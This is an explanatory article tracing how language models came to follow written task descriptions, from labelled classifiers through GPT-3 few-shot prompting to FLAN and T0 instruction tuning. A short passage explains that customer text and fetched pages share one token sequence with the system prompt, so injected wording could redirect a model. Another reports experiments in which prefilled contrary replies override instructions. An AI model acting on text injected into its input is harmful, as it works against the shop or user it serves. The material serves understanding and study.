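# How language models came to follow instructions, and what changed when tasks were described instead of labelled

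## Labels and descriptions as two ways to define a task

Instruction following is the ability of a language model to carry out a task that a person describes in ordinary words. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and estimates what comes next; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. Until about 2020, a developer who wanted software to sort messages or pick names out of documents usually collected thousands of examples labelled with the correct answers and trained a separate model for each job. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, put the turning point in 2019, when researchers showed that a model built to predict words could also answer a question typed into it. The older method defines a task by examples, while the newer one defines it by a written description and can use the same model for many tasks.

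An online shop might want to send refund requests to one team and all other customer messages to another. Sorting messages by purpose is a standard problem. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020) introduced BANKING77, a widely used collection of 13,083 customer service queries about banking, each labelled with one of 77 purposes, or "intents".

### Five thousand labelled messages

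Under the older method, the shop pays people, known as annotators, to mark each of 5,000 past messages as "refund" or "other". The result is a labelled dataset, a collection of inputs each paired with the correct output. Training a model on such pairs is called supervised learning.

The simplest standard model is logistic regression, which Jurafsky and Martin use to introduce the subject. The program first turns a message into numbers, for instance a 1 if the word "refund" occurs and a 0 if it doesn't. It multiplies each number by a weight, which is positive if the word counts towards the label "refund" and negative if it counts against it. It then adds the results and a constant to get a score z, which the function 1/(1 + e^−z) converts into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probability is above a threshold of 0.5, called the decision boundary, the message goes to the refund team.

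Training is the search for the weights. The program compares its probabilities with the annotators' labels, nudges each weight in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats. Suppose it ends up with 2.4 for "refund", 0.3 for "never", −1.8 for "thanks" and −1.0 for the constant (made-up numbers, with every other word at zero):

| Message | Score | Probability of "refund" | Goes to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
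| I would like a refund for the blue jacket | 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4 | 0.80 | refund team |
| Thanks, the refund arrived | 2.4 − 1.8 − 1.0 = −0.4 | 0.40 | other |
| My refund never came | 2.4 + 0.3 − 1.0 = 1.7 | 0.85 | refund team |

Larger models learn their own features instead of using a list of words, but they also infer a boundary from labels. The rule behind the labels, "the customer is asking for money back", does not appear in the weights or the training data, though the shop must have told the annotators what to look for. Weller, Lourie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning from Task Descriptions* that this is odd, because developers write a definition that contains everything a person needs to do the task, use it to produce labels, and then discard it before training.

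The last message in the table shows how a label can leave a task unclear, since "request refund" doesn't specify whether it covers customers chasing a refund they have already requested. In a list of customer messages printed in *SPILL* (2025), a paper on grouping messages by intent, "I need a refund on an item I have not received" is labelled "request refund", while "I requested a refund, and never received it" is labelled "Refund not showing up". The two messages share most of their key words, so a model can learn to separate them only if the data contain enough of both kinds and the annotators labelled them consistently.

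### One written sentence

Under the newer method, the shop writes: "Decide whether the customer is asking for money back. Answer 'refund' or 'other'." It adds a message below and gives the whole text to a language model, without anyone having labelled examples for this task.

This works because of how developers train language models. They break an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed it to a neural network. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Formally, it minimises the average of −log p(next token). This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a pre-trained model, or base model. It needs no annotators, because the next token in the text serves as the label. It also uses far more text than any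 labelled dataset contains. Jurafsky and Martin report that the developers of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. A model learns some grammar from this training, but predicting well what follows "The square root of 4 is" also takes a little arithmetic, and other sentences require facts about the world.

A classification task can then be written as a sentence for the model to finish. Jurafsky and Martin give the model a text that ends "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The shop can do the same with "refund" and "other". The trained classifier computes P(label | message), with the task fixed in its weights, whereas the language model computes P(label | description, message), so the same weights perform a different task when the description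 changes. The usual explanation for why this works is that the web contains many questions followed by answers and many sentences next to their translations, so a correct answer is often a likely continuation.

The prompt is all the text a model gets before it answers. A zero-shot prompt only describes the task, while a few-shot prompt also includes a few worked examples. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) includes a three-shot prompt for BANKING77. It gives three bank customers' queries, each labelled with its intent ("My physical card is not working" is labelled "card not working"), and then a fourth query whose intent the model must fill in.

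Those three examples don't change the model's weights, even though they look like a tiny labelled dataset. Researchers call this kind of learning in-context learning, and its effects end with the conversation. Fine-tuning, which trains a pre-trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, does change the weights, so its effects carry over into every later use. The shop could fine-tune a pre-trained model on its 5,000 labelled messages, which was a common way to build a good classifier around 2020. Both methods can therefore use a pre-trained model, but they differ in whether the model receives the task as labels during training or as text at the time of use.

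### Who decides, and what a change of rule costs

With labels, the shop's manager writes guidelines, but the annotators decide the individual cases, and the model learns from all their decisions, including the mistakes. In *Label Errors in the Tobacco3482 Dataset*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) reviewed every document in a dataset commonly used to test document classifiers. They judged 11.7% of the documents improperly annotated and found that 16.7% had more than one valid label. With a prompt, the writer specifies the task alone, perhaps in ten minutes, without a second annotator who might disagree.

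Now suppose the shop decides that customers chasing an approved refund should go to the payments team, which handles part of "other". This takes one more sentence in the prompt. With labels, someone has to find and relabel every such message among the 5,000, then retrain the model. If there are only a handful, someone also has to collect more.

*Tackling Concept Shift in Text Classification using Entailment-style Modeling* (Roychowdhury, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger case at Amazon, where the guidelines for rating how well a product fits a customer's search changed. Trousers for ages three to four, previously "irrelevant" to a search for a two-year-old's clothes, became a "substitute". To build a dataset for studying the change, Amazon had at least three judges rate each of 62,500 pairs of searches and products under the new guidelines. The paper proposes a partly textual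 remedy. The researchers fine-tuned the old classifier on pairs with a short statement attached, of the form "changed from irrelevant to substitute", which the model had to accept or reject. They report that in use this saved 75% of direct labelling costs over three months, though the team still needed some new labels.

The shop with a prompt still needs some labels. It can edit the prompt in a minute, but to check whether the edit worked, it needs a test set of messages that people have already labelled. A few hundred may be enough, whereas training took thousands. A prompted model can do well on such a test. In *RuleChef* (2026), one got over 98% of 200 BANKING77 queries right, though these covered only 25 of the 77 intents.

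### What nobody wrote down, and how an error comes to light

Real messages include cases that a manager doesn't anticipate. For example, a customer may want an exchange, or the difference back after paying the wrong price. An annotator has to label such a message anyway, so the labels contain some answer, good or bad, for cases the guidelines don't cover. A one-sentence description contains no answer for them, but the model still produces one. It could in principle ask what the shop wants, as a new employee might, but Jurafsky and Martin note that language models tend to avoid clarifying questions and so misjudge what people want from them.

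Labels are incomplete too, because they record a decision without the reason for it. Where categories overlap, as some in BANKING77 do, a later reader may be unable to tell whether a label was a considered judgement or a mistake.

This affects how people track down errors. With a trained classifier, they mostly look at wrong answers in bulk and guess at the cause. *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (2024) does this with a model for BANKING77. The model had put three queries about getting a spare card under a label for topping up by card. All three contained the word "card", which suggested that the model tied the word more strongly to the wrong label. There is no written rule to correct, so the natural repair is to add or change examples. The labels can also be at fault, and Lim and colleagues traced 35% of a leading model's mistakes on their document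 collection to such problems.

When a model misapplies a prompt, the writer can start by rereading the prompt. If "asking for money back" turns out to cover people who chase an old refund, the writer can see the ambiguity and remove it. Errors are harder to fix when the wording is already clear, because the writer can only test other wordings or ask the model for its reasons. Asking may not help, since a language model may not be able to explain why it chose a category, as Jurafsky and Martin warn, and it will often give a plausible explanation anyway.

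### One sequence of tokens

In a working service, the developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places ahead of whatever the user types. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) contains a typical system prompt for sorting bank customers' queries. The prompt gives the model the role of an expert classifier, lists the possible intents, and includes an instruction to give some reasoning followed by the exact label. The user message contains the customer's query and a short request to classify it.

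Developers write these as separate parts, but the software joins them into one string, with markers to show where each part begins, and splits the string into tokens. The model receives the tokens as a single sequence, which also includes any text the software fetches along the way. If the shop's assistant looks up its returns policy before answering, the policy page's tokens come after the system prompt and the customer's message, and each can affect what the model writes next.

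A trained classifier treats "mark this as a refund" in a customer's message as more text to classify, not as an instruction. In a prompt, the customer's words are in the same form as the shop's instruction, and the model could follow either. Putting them together can also weaken the effect of the shop's instruction. In their survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, Lou, Zhang and Yin (2024) list details that people notice in an instruction but models tend to miss when they get it as one long sequence, including negations and limits on which answers to give.

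### Continuing a text and carrying out a task

Pre-training rewards a model for continuing text, and the most likely continuation of an instruction isn't always what was requested. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two failures of an early GPT model. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it wrote another request, to explain the theory of gravity. Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it wrote that the small dog crossed the road. Both are reasonable continuations, since many web pages consist of one exercise after another. Lou and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-2, a 2019 model, did poorly with instructions written for human annotators, which had long been used to produce labelled datasets.

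Weller and colleagues measured the gap in 2020. In their test, ZEST, each task is a question to be answered for about twenty passages, such as whether a visitor can hike to a waterfall in a given national park. They fine-tuned T5, a model with 11 billion weights, on 538 tasks and tested it on 599 new ones. A task counted as done only if the model scored at least 90% across all its passages, on a measure that penalises both wrong answers and missed ones. The best version completed 12% of the tasks. The standard was severe, since one of the researchers completed only 42% of the 55 tasks he or she tried by hand. A more telling result came from tasks whose descriptions annotators had altered slightly to ask for something else, such as a canyon instead of a waterfall. The model handled both the original and the altered task in only 5% of cases.

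T5's input already included the description, and T5 had a good deal of training on descriptions, but it still often failed to follow them. Current models routinely do what a description says. What makes a model treat a description as an instruction, and what goes wrong when it does?

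## GPT-3 and tasks given by a few examples in the prompt

In 2020, Weller and colleagues found that T5 often failed to follow task descriptions. The same year, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for any of those tasks. The idea of putting the task into the model's input was a little older than GPT-3.

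### Questions, hints and blanks

McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, rewrote every example in labelled datasets for ten tasks, including translation, summarisation and judging film reviews, as a question, a passage and an answer. For translation, the question was "What is the translation from English to German?" One network learned all ten tasks, with only the question to indicate which one to do. Because it could copy words from the question into its answer, the researchers could change the options at test time from "positive" and "negative" to "happy" and "angry" with little loss of accuracy. But the network needed labelled data for every task, in some cases hundreds of thousands of examples.

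In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 only to predict the next token of about eight million web pages. They expected a large enough model to pick up the tasks that such pages happen to demonstrate. To get a summary of a news article, they added "TL;DR:" at the end, short for "too long; didn't read", which often comes before a summary online. On a measure of overlap with human-written summaries, GPT-2 scored 21.4 with this hint and 15.0 without it. The hint clearly changed the model's output but didn't make it good at summarizing, since three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0.

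For translation, GPT-2's prompt contained several example pairs in the form "English sentence = French sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign. GPT-2 scored 5 from English to French on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale of 0 to 100. From French to English it scored 11.5, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), described obtaining such results "simply by prompting the trained model in the right way".

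Other researchers kept fine-tuning but had the model fill in a blank. For a question about a passage, they put the words "Based on the previous passage" between the passage and the question and left a gap at the end. The program read "Yes" in the gap as true and "No" as false. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured how much this wording helps. They fine-tuned the same 355-million-weight model on growing amounts of data, once with the blank and once with an ordinary classifier on top, and plotted accuracy against the number of examples. The average horizontal gap between the two curves is the number of extra examples the classifier needs to match the prompted model. The classifier needed about 3,500 more on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and about 750 more on a set of yes-or-no questions. On WiC, which asks whether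 a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the prompted model needed about 420 more examples than the classifier.

They also replaced answer words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names. On MNLI, the prompt kept nearly all of its advantage, because a model can learn what an arbitrary name stands for from thousands of examples. On a dataset of only 250 examples, the advantage fell from the equivalent of 90 extra training examples to 12. When data are scarce, much of a prompt's value comes from words whose meaning the model has already learned.

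### GPT-3's design and results

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models of the same design, from 125 million weights up to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 300 billion tokens each. They then tested the models zero-shot (with no examples), one-shot (with one worked example) and few-shot (with as many examples as would fit in the models' 2,048-token limit, usually 10 to 100). For many tasks, the few-shot prompt had no instruction, and only the examples showed what the task was.

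| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA), % | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA), % | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| French to English, BLEU | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to French, BLEU | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| High-school reading tests (RACE), % | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

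The earlier results came from systems trained on labelled data for the task, except on LAMBADA, which has no training set. The trivia result is the most impressive, because the system that scored 68.0 could also search 21 million documents, while GPT-3 answered from its weights. The French-to-English result is weaker than it looks, because Brown and colleagues doubted that 35.0 was the best supervised systems could do.

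LAMBADA shows most clearly what examples can add. The task is to supply the last word of a passage, but nothing in a language model's input indicates that the word must be the last, and many of GPT-2's errors were words that continued the sentence sensibly without ending it. Brown and colleagues wrote their examples as sentences with a blank at the end, each followed by the missing word. With enough of these examples, GPT-3 gained ten points. With only one it did worse than with none, presumably because a single example doesn't establish a pattern. The smallest of the eight models lost almost 20 points in the few-shot format. The ability to use examples thus grew with model size, which was the paper's main finding across tasks.

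On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. BERT-Large, a much smaller model fine-tuned on 125,000 examples, averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. On one of the tasks, WiC, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, about the same as guessing (50%), and rewording the prompt several ways didn't help. GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two sentences. On ANLI, a hard set of questions about whether one statement follows from another, all the smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than chance.

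A bug in a filter left some test questions in GPT-3's training text, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues estimated that the leaked questions made little difference to the scores on most datasets. They took the worked examples from labelled training sets and sometimes used further labelled data to choose how many to show. Few-shot prompting therefore still needed labels, though dozens rather than thousands.

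GPT-3 could reliably add two-digit numbers, but its scores have since been surpassed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a recent base model, includes tests of other base models that can solve difficult mathematics problems with no examples in the prompt, though not on every attempt.

### What the examples do

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples or recognises one that it met in training. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues argued for recognition in 2021. On their account, the model treats the prompt as a document written with some task in mind and works out which task that probably is. Written as a sum over possible tasks (the original is an integral over what they call concepts), the prediction is:

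p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

Each possible task makes its own prediction, and the prediction counts in proportion to how probable the task is given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, if the examples are independent once the task is fixed, that probability is proportional to

p(task) × p(example 1 | task) × … × p(example n | task)

Suppose the online shop from the previous section gives a model a few messages labelled A or B, with no description of the task. A might mean "is complaining" or "wants money back". Suppose also that sorting by complaints is nine times as common in the training text as sorting by refund requests, but that each example is four times as likely under the refund rule (both numbers are made up). A cheerful request for a refund labelled A could be one such example. After one example, the probability of the refund rule is 31% (odds of 4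 to 9). After two it is 64% (16 to 9), and after three it is 88% (64 to 9).

This explains how so few examples can be enough, since they only have to identify a task that the model can already do. Xie and colleagues proved that this works for artificial text generated by a mixture of simple random processes, and small networks trained on such text did pick up tasks from examples. But web text isn't generated that way, and the formula doesn't specify how a network would carry out the calculation. It also explains little about tasks absent from the training text, because they start with a probability of about zero.

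In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues proposed part of the mechanism by which models use examples in a prompt. Language models contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. Some of them, called induction heads, locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. If the text has contained "A B" and now reaches "A" again, the head makes "B" more likely. In a prompt where every example ends with "Intent:" and a label, an induction head at the last "Intent:" raises the probability of the labels that followed the earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form quite suddenly during training, at the same time as the model gets much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

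Copying explains why a model keeps to the format of its examples and why it makes some of its mistakes. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), researchers reordered the options in multiple-choice examples so that the correct one was more often D, and the model's answers shifted towards D. But copying alone can't determine which of several earlier labels suits a new message. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt disabled different kinds of heads and found that few-shot performance, especially in larger models, depended mainly on heads that carry a compact representation of the task, rather than on the induction heads that copy. Many of these task heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

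In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in prompt examples with random ones from the same set. Across 12 models, including GPT-3, accuracy barely fell, though it should have fallen a lot if the models were learning tasks from those labels. Accuracy depended more on the examples showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. This favours the view that models recognise tasks they learned in training, provided that most of the evidence for a task comes from the texts and the layout and not from the pairing of text and label. On this view, the shop's examples would show that customer messages are to be sorted into "refund" and "other", and the model would already have learned what a refund is.

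A year later Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels, so that every favourable review in the prompt was labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". Small models kept using the words in their normal sense. The largest models followed the reversed labels, which they couldn't have done by recognising the usual task and ignoring how the examples were labelled. So large models can learn a mapping from the prompt even when it contradicts their training. But *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) cites several studies in which the ordinary meanings of words still restrict what a model learns.

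The two results can be reconciled. Random labels follow no alternative rule, so a model loses little by falling back on the obvious one, whereas reversed labels consistently follow a different rule. Errors in the examples hurt performance when the model has no obvious rule to fall back on. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that a single corrupted example substantially lowers performance when a model has to infer an unfamiliar rule.

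### The order of the examples and a correction for bias

Early few-shot prompts gave erratic results. Yao Lu and colleagues showed in 2021 that reordering the same examples could move a model from nearly the best known accuracy to random guessing. In the same year, Tony Zhao and colleagues traced much of the instability in GPT-3 to a bias towards labels that appeared often or late in the prompt, and towards words that were common in the training text.

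Their correction measures the tilt and divides it out. Suppose the shop's prompt has three examples labelled "refund" and one labelled "other", with a "refund" last. The developer first enters "N/A" as the customer's message. It contains no information, so an unbiased model would give each label 0.5. Suppose this model gives "refund" 0.7 and "other" 0.3. The developer then divides the probabilities for every real message by these two numbers and rescales the results to add up to 1 (all the numbers are made up):

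| Message | "Refund" before | "Other" before | After division | "Refund" after | "Other" after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where is my parcel? | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.86 and 1.33 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| I want my money back | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.29 and 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The message about the parcel is now labelled "other", and the request for money keeps its label. With two labels, this amounts to moving the decision boundary from 0.5 to 0.7. The method needs no labelled data, and Zhao and colleagues reported gains in average accuracy of up to 30 percentage points. Brown and colleagues had already done something similar on three datasets, dividing the probability of each answer by its probability after the bare word "Answer:". The method can only remove a bias that is the same for every message, so it doesn't help when the model misunderstands a particular one.

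Developers today seldom need such a correction, because they mostly write instructions for models trained to follow them and often let the model reason before it answers. Examples are still useful, however. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether recent commercial models could keep track of positions in a network of fruit names without reasoning before they answered. The models improved substantially with more examples, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% accuracy with 32.

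Base models are also still sensitive to which examples they get. The developers of AliceAI found that both the quality and the length of worked solutions could change mathematics scores considerably, and that longer solutions generally helped. On harder problems they left the examples out, because examples can shorten the model's own reasoning even when the prompt doesn't ask for short answers. Neither of these experiments varied the order of the examples or the frequency of labels, so they don't show that the old biases have gone.

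### When the examples contradict the instruction

Because examples can specify a task without an instruction, they can also conflict with one. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, included an early test of this. The prompt contained an alternating pattern and an instruction to break it. Every model did poorly, but in most families the smallest model got a few right while the larger models got none, possibly because the smallest was worse at detecting the pattern. GPT-4 was one of the few large models to get any right.

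Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, measured how many contrary examples it takes to override an instruction. In one version, the user first tells the model to answer "USA" to every question. Between 1 and 50 factual questions follow, each with the reply "EU", which the researchers wrote in the assistant's place. The model then answers a new question itself. Other versions use whole sentences as the fixed answer, or require varied answers, such as translations into Russian when the earlier replies are in French. The researchers tested 13 models, with 35 sets of questions at each of 12 conversation lengths.

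The table gives the share of trials in which a model followed the instruction, averaged over all lengths, and the number of contrary replies at which that share first fell to half or less:

| Model | Fixed answers | Half or less at | Varied answers | Half or less at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
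| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |
| Average of all 13 | 27% | 7 | 43% | 12 |

For several models, a single contrary reply was enough. The results with fixed answers had no significant correlation with general ability, as measured by a test of graduate-level science questions. Camassa and Shiller couldn't explain why Llama 3.3 did so well.

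The content of the instruction also mattered, at least for some models. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to repeat "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round" in 87% of trials, and instructions to repeat the opposite statements in 6%. The average over both kinds of instruction is therefore a poor guide to how the model would treat either kind.

Most models kept following the instruction for longer when their answers varied, and Camassa and Shiller ran two more tests on three of the models to find out why. In one, the model had to read each question and classify it in a single word. It followed the instruction 43% of the time on average, hardly more than the 39% when it had to answer "USA" every time. In the other, it had to ignore the question and write a few sentences on a set topic, and it did so 57% of the time on average for one topic and 69% for the other. Models therefore seem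 to keep following the instruction because their answers vary, rather than because they have to think about the question. We would expect this if induction heads help cause the failures, since they can most easily copy a short string that is repeated word for word. However, the evidence comes from only three models, and Llama 3.3 did better with single words than with sentences.

Letting a model reason before answering greatly improved the results for the two models tested this way. With fixed answers, Hermes-4 70B rose from 2% to 68%, and GPT-5.2 rose from either 10% or 17% (the paper gives both figures) to 64%. With varied answers, GPT-5.2 reached 92%.

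The reasoning that Hermes-4 wrote in failed trials shows two different kinds of failure. In one trial it wrote that the instruction called for Russian but the earlier replies were in French, and that the user had probably made a mistake in the instruction. It then translated into French. This resembles the Bayesian account, with 43 examples outweighing one sentence. A person who saw a customer accept 43 French translations without complaint might also wonder whether the original order was wrong. In another trial the model wrote that the response should be "USA" and then answered "EU". No interpretation of the user's wishes explains that answer, which looks more like copying.

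Camassa and Shiller also tried warning the models that the earlier replies had been fixed in advance. With the warning, five of six models followed the instruction more often, and Gemma-3 12B went from 14% to 54%. Llama 3.3 dropped from 100% to 52%, perhaps by chance, since each length had only 15 trials.

The set-up is artificial, since real conversations seldom contain dozens of identical wrong answers, and newer models have replaced several of those tested. But a conflict can arise with far fewer examples. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* gives a model a new definition of a word and then one sentence that uses the word. How the model interprets the definition depends on how the definition and the sentence are related.

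Training after pre-training affects how well a model keeps to an instruction. Camassa and Shiller compared three successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, a model whose developers publish the intermediate stages. After fine-tuning on example answers alone, the model followed the instruction in 4% of trials, with both fixed and varied answers. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers raised this to 11% with fixed answers and 22% with varied ones. A last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, brought no further improvement.

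## FLAN and T0, trained on datasets rewritten as instructions

GPT-3 often needed examples in its prompt to do a task well. In 2021 three research groups tried to train models that needed only a description of the task. They took existing labelled datasets, added a written instruction to every input, and fine-tuned a pre-trained model on dozens of these tasks at once, a method now known as instruction tuning. They then tested the model on kinds of task they had left out of training.

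Weller and colleagues had fine-tuned T5 on hundreds of task descriptions a year earlier, but all of them were questions about a passage. The new experiments mixed tasks as different as translation, summarising and judging reviews. A good score on a new kind of task would suggest, though not prove, that the model had learned to use instructions in general.

### One example in several wordings

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. In the first training example of RTE, a standard dataset for this task, the premise is "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet" and the hypothesis, which doesn't follow, is "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq". An older kind of classifier receives the two sentences and learns to output one of two numbers. Webson and Pavlick (2021) point out in *Do Prompt-Based Models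 Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* that a person asked to answer 0 or 1 with no explanation would need many attempts to work out what the numbers meant.

A template turns the example into a question. It is a piece of text with gaps, which a program fills from the dataset. With P for the premise and H for the hypothesis, three templates are:

| Template | Correct answer here |
| --- | --- |
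| If P is true, is it also true that H? | no |
| Suppose P. Can we infer that H? | no |
| P. Are we justified in saying that H? | no |

The first comes from the work on T0, a 2021 model, and the other two come from Webson and Pavlick's tests of it. Changing the wording doesn't change the label, so nobody has to annotate the data again.

### Natural Instructions

The earliest of the three groups took its instructions from annotators' guidelines, which developers usually discard before training. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2022) obtained the guidelines for nine datasets from the datasets' creators and split them into steps that could stand alone. The result, Natural Instructions, has 61 tasks and 193,000 instances, each pairing an input with its correct output.

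One task is to write a question about how long an event lasts. Its instructions contain a definition, a list of things to avoid, and good and bad examples with reasons. For the sentence "He spent two hours on his homework", a question about how long he did his homework is a bad example, because the sentence already contains the answer.

Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a fairly small model, on some of the tasks and tested it on the others. It did 19% better with instructions than without. Adding training tasks kept improving the version with instructions but not the version without them. Both remained far below the estimated upper limit, whereas people who read the instructions got over 96% of a sample of 240 instances right.

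An early version of the paper, *Natural-Instructions* (2021), also tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning. Good examples helped it a lot and definitions helped a little, but bad examples and lists of things to avoid tended to make its performance worse.

### FLAN

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) at Google worked on a much larger scale. They tuned a pre-trained model of 137 billion weights on 62 datasets and named the result FLAN. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, typically a sentence long. Up to three reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review with a given sentiment. For classification tasks they listed the permitted answers, because a model may otherwise spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes".

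To make sure that a test task was new to the model, they sorted the datasets into 12 groups by type of task and held out a whole group at a time. Before testing inference, they removed every inference dataset from the training data, along with the paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is close to judging whether one follows from the other. They had to tune a separate model for each group they tested.

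FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 it also beat GPT-3 with examples in the prompt. The figure of 20 somewhat overstates FLAN's advantage, because for each dataset Wei and colleagues used the template that did best on labelled development examples. The gains were large on inference and on questions about a passage. But FLAN beat its own base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, most of which were written as unfinished sentences. Pre-training had already taught the base model to finish sentences, so an instruction to do so added little.

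They then varied the training to see what the gains depended on, in what researchers call ablations.

To test the effect of training on more task groups, Wei and colleagues held out inference, factual questions and common sense, and trained on between one and seven of the remaining groups. The average score on the held-out tasks rose with nearly every group they added and was still rising at seven. Only the sentiment group contributed almost nothing. Because they added the groups in a fixed order, the experiment can't show which of them helped most.

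Tuning substantially improved the larger models, with 68 and 137 billion weights, on held-out tasks, but it made the smaller ones, with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion weights, worse. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 training tasks used up a small model's capacity, while a large model still had room to learn to follow instructions.

**The instructions themselves.** To test whether the instructions mattered or only the practice on many tasks, Wei and colleagues trained two other versions of the model. One was trained on bare inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." followed by its French translation. The other had only the name of the task and dataset in front of each input. Both did substantially worse on new tasks than the version trained with instructions. The comparison with bare inputs is a little unfair, because that model was tested with instructions but trained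 without them. The comparison with dataset names is stronger, because that model did worse even when the test also used names.

### T0 and its volunteers' prompts

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) got similar results from T0, a version of T5 with 11 billion weights, less than a tenth as many as FLAN. They put out an open call to researchers for prompts, and 36 people from 24 institutions contributed. At the time of the paper, the collection had 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, and T0 was trained on 39 of those datasets.

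The contributors could write as they liked, as long as a fluent English speaker would understand the task. For a dataset of paired questions from the website Quora, one contributor wrote as an administrator who can merge posts that have the same meaning and wants to know whether to merge these two.

Sanh and colleagues held out four kinds of task at once: inference, pronoun reference, word meanings and sentence completion. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, although GPT-3 is 16 times larger. Sanh and colleagues reported T0's median score over all prompts for a dataset, which is a stricter measure than FLAN's score with its best template. GPT-3's published scores come from one prompt per dataset, and the choice of prompt mattered. When Sanh and colleagues tested GPT-3 on RTE with ten prompts, it scored 58.8% with the prompt from the GPT-3 paper and a median of 53% with the other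 nine, which is close to chance.

The variety of prompts seems to have helped. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 datasets and narrowed the spread of scores across wordings on 7. Adding datasets also raised the scores, but didn't consistently make the model less sensitive to wording.

T0 did badly on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the best ending for a passage. Its median score was 33.7% with instructions and 57.9% without them. FLAN had shown the same weakness when completing unfinished sentences.

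The two papers reported different results for small models. A version of T0 with 3 billion weights improved on new tasks, while FLAN's method harmed a model with 8 billion. Sanh and colleagues offered two possible reasons but tested neither: T5 had learned to fill gaps in text before it learned to continue text, and their prompts were more varied. Whatever the reason, the model size at which tuning starts to help varies from one setup to another.

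### Larger collections, and what the scores measure

Later work mostly added tasks. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected more than 1,600 in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, in several languages. The English part has 757 tasks for training and 119 tasks of 12 other types for testing, according to *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization* (2023). Google's Flan-T5 followed in late 2022. According to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, the Flan-T5 models have 80 million to 11 billion weights and were trained on 1,836 tasks, including examples with written-out reasoning. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, merged the main public collections, added templates, and mixed different kinds of prompt in training. Models tuned on it did better than models tuned on the earlier collections, often by a wide margin, including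 on tests they hadn't trained for.

As the training collections grew, fewer kinds of task remained that a model had never seen. Flan-T5's training included natural language inference, for example, so its scores on inference don't measure whether it can do a new kind of task from an instruction.

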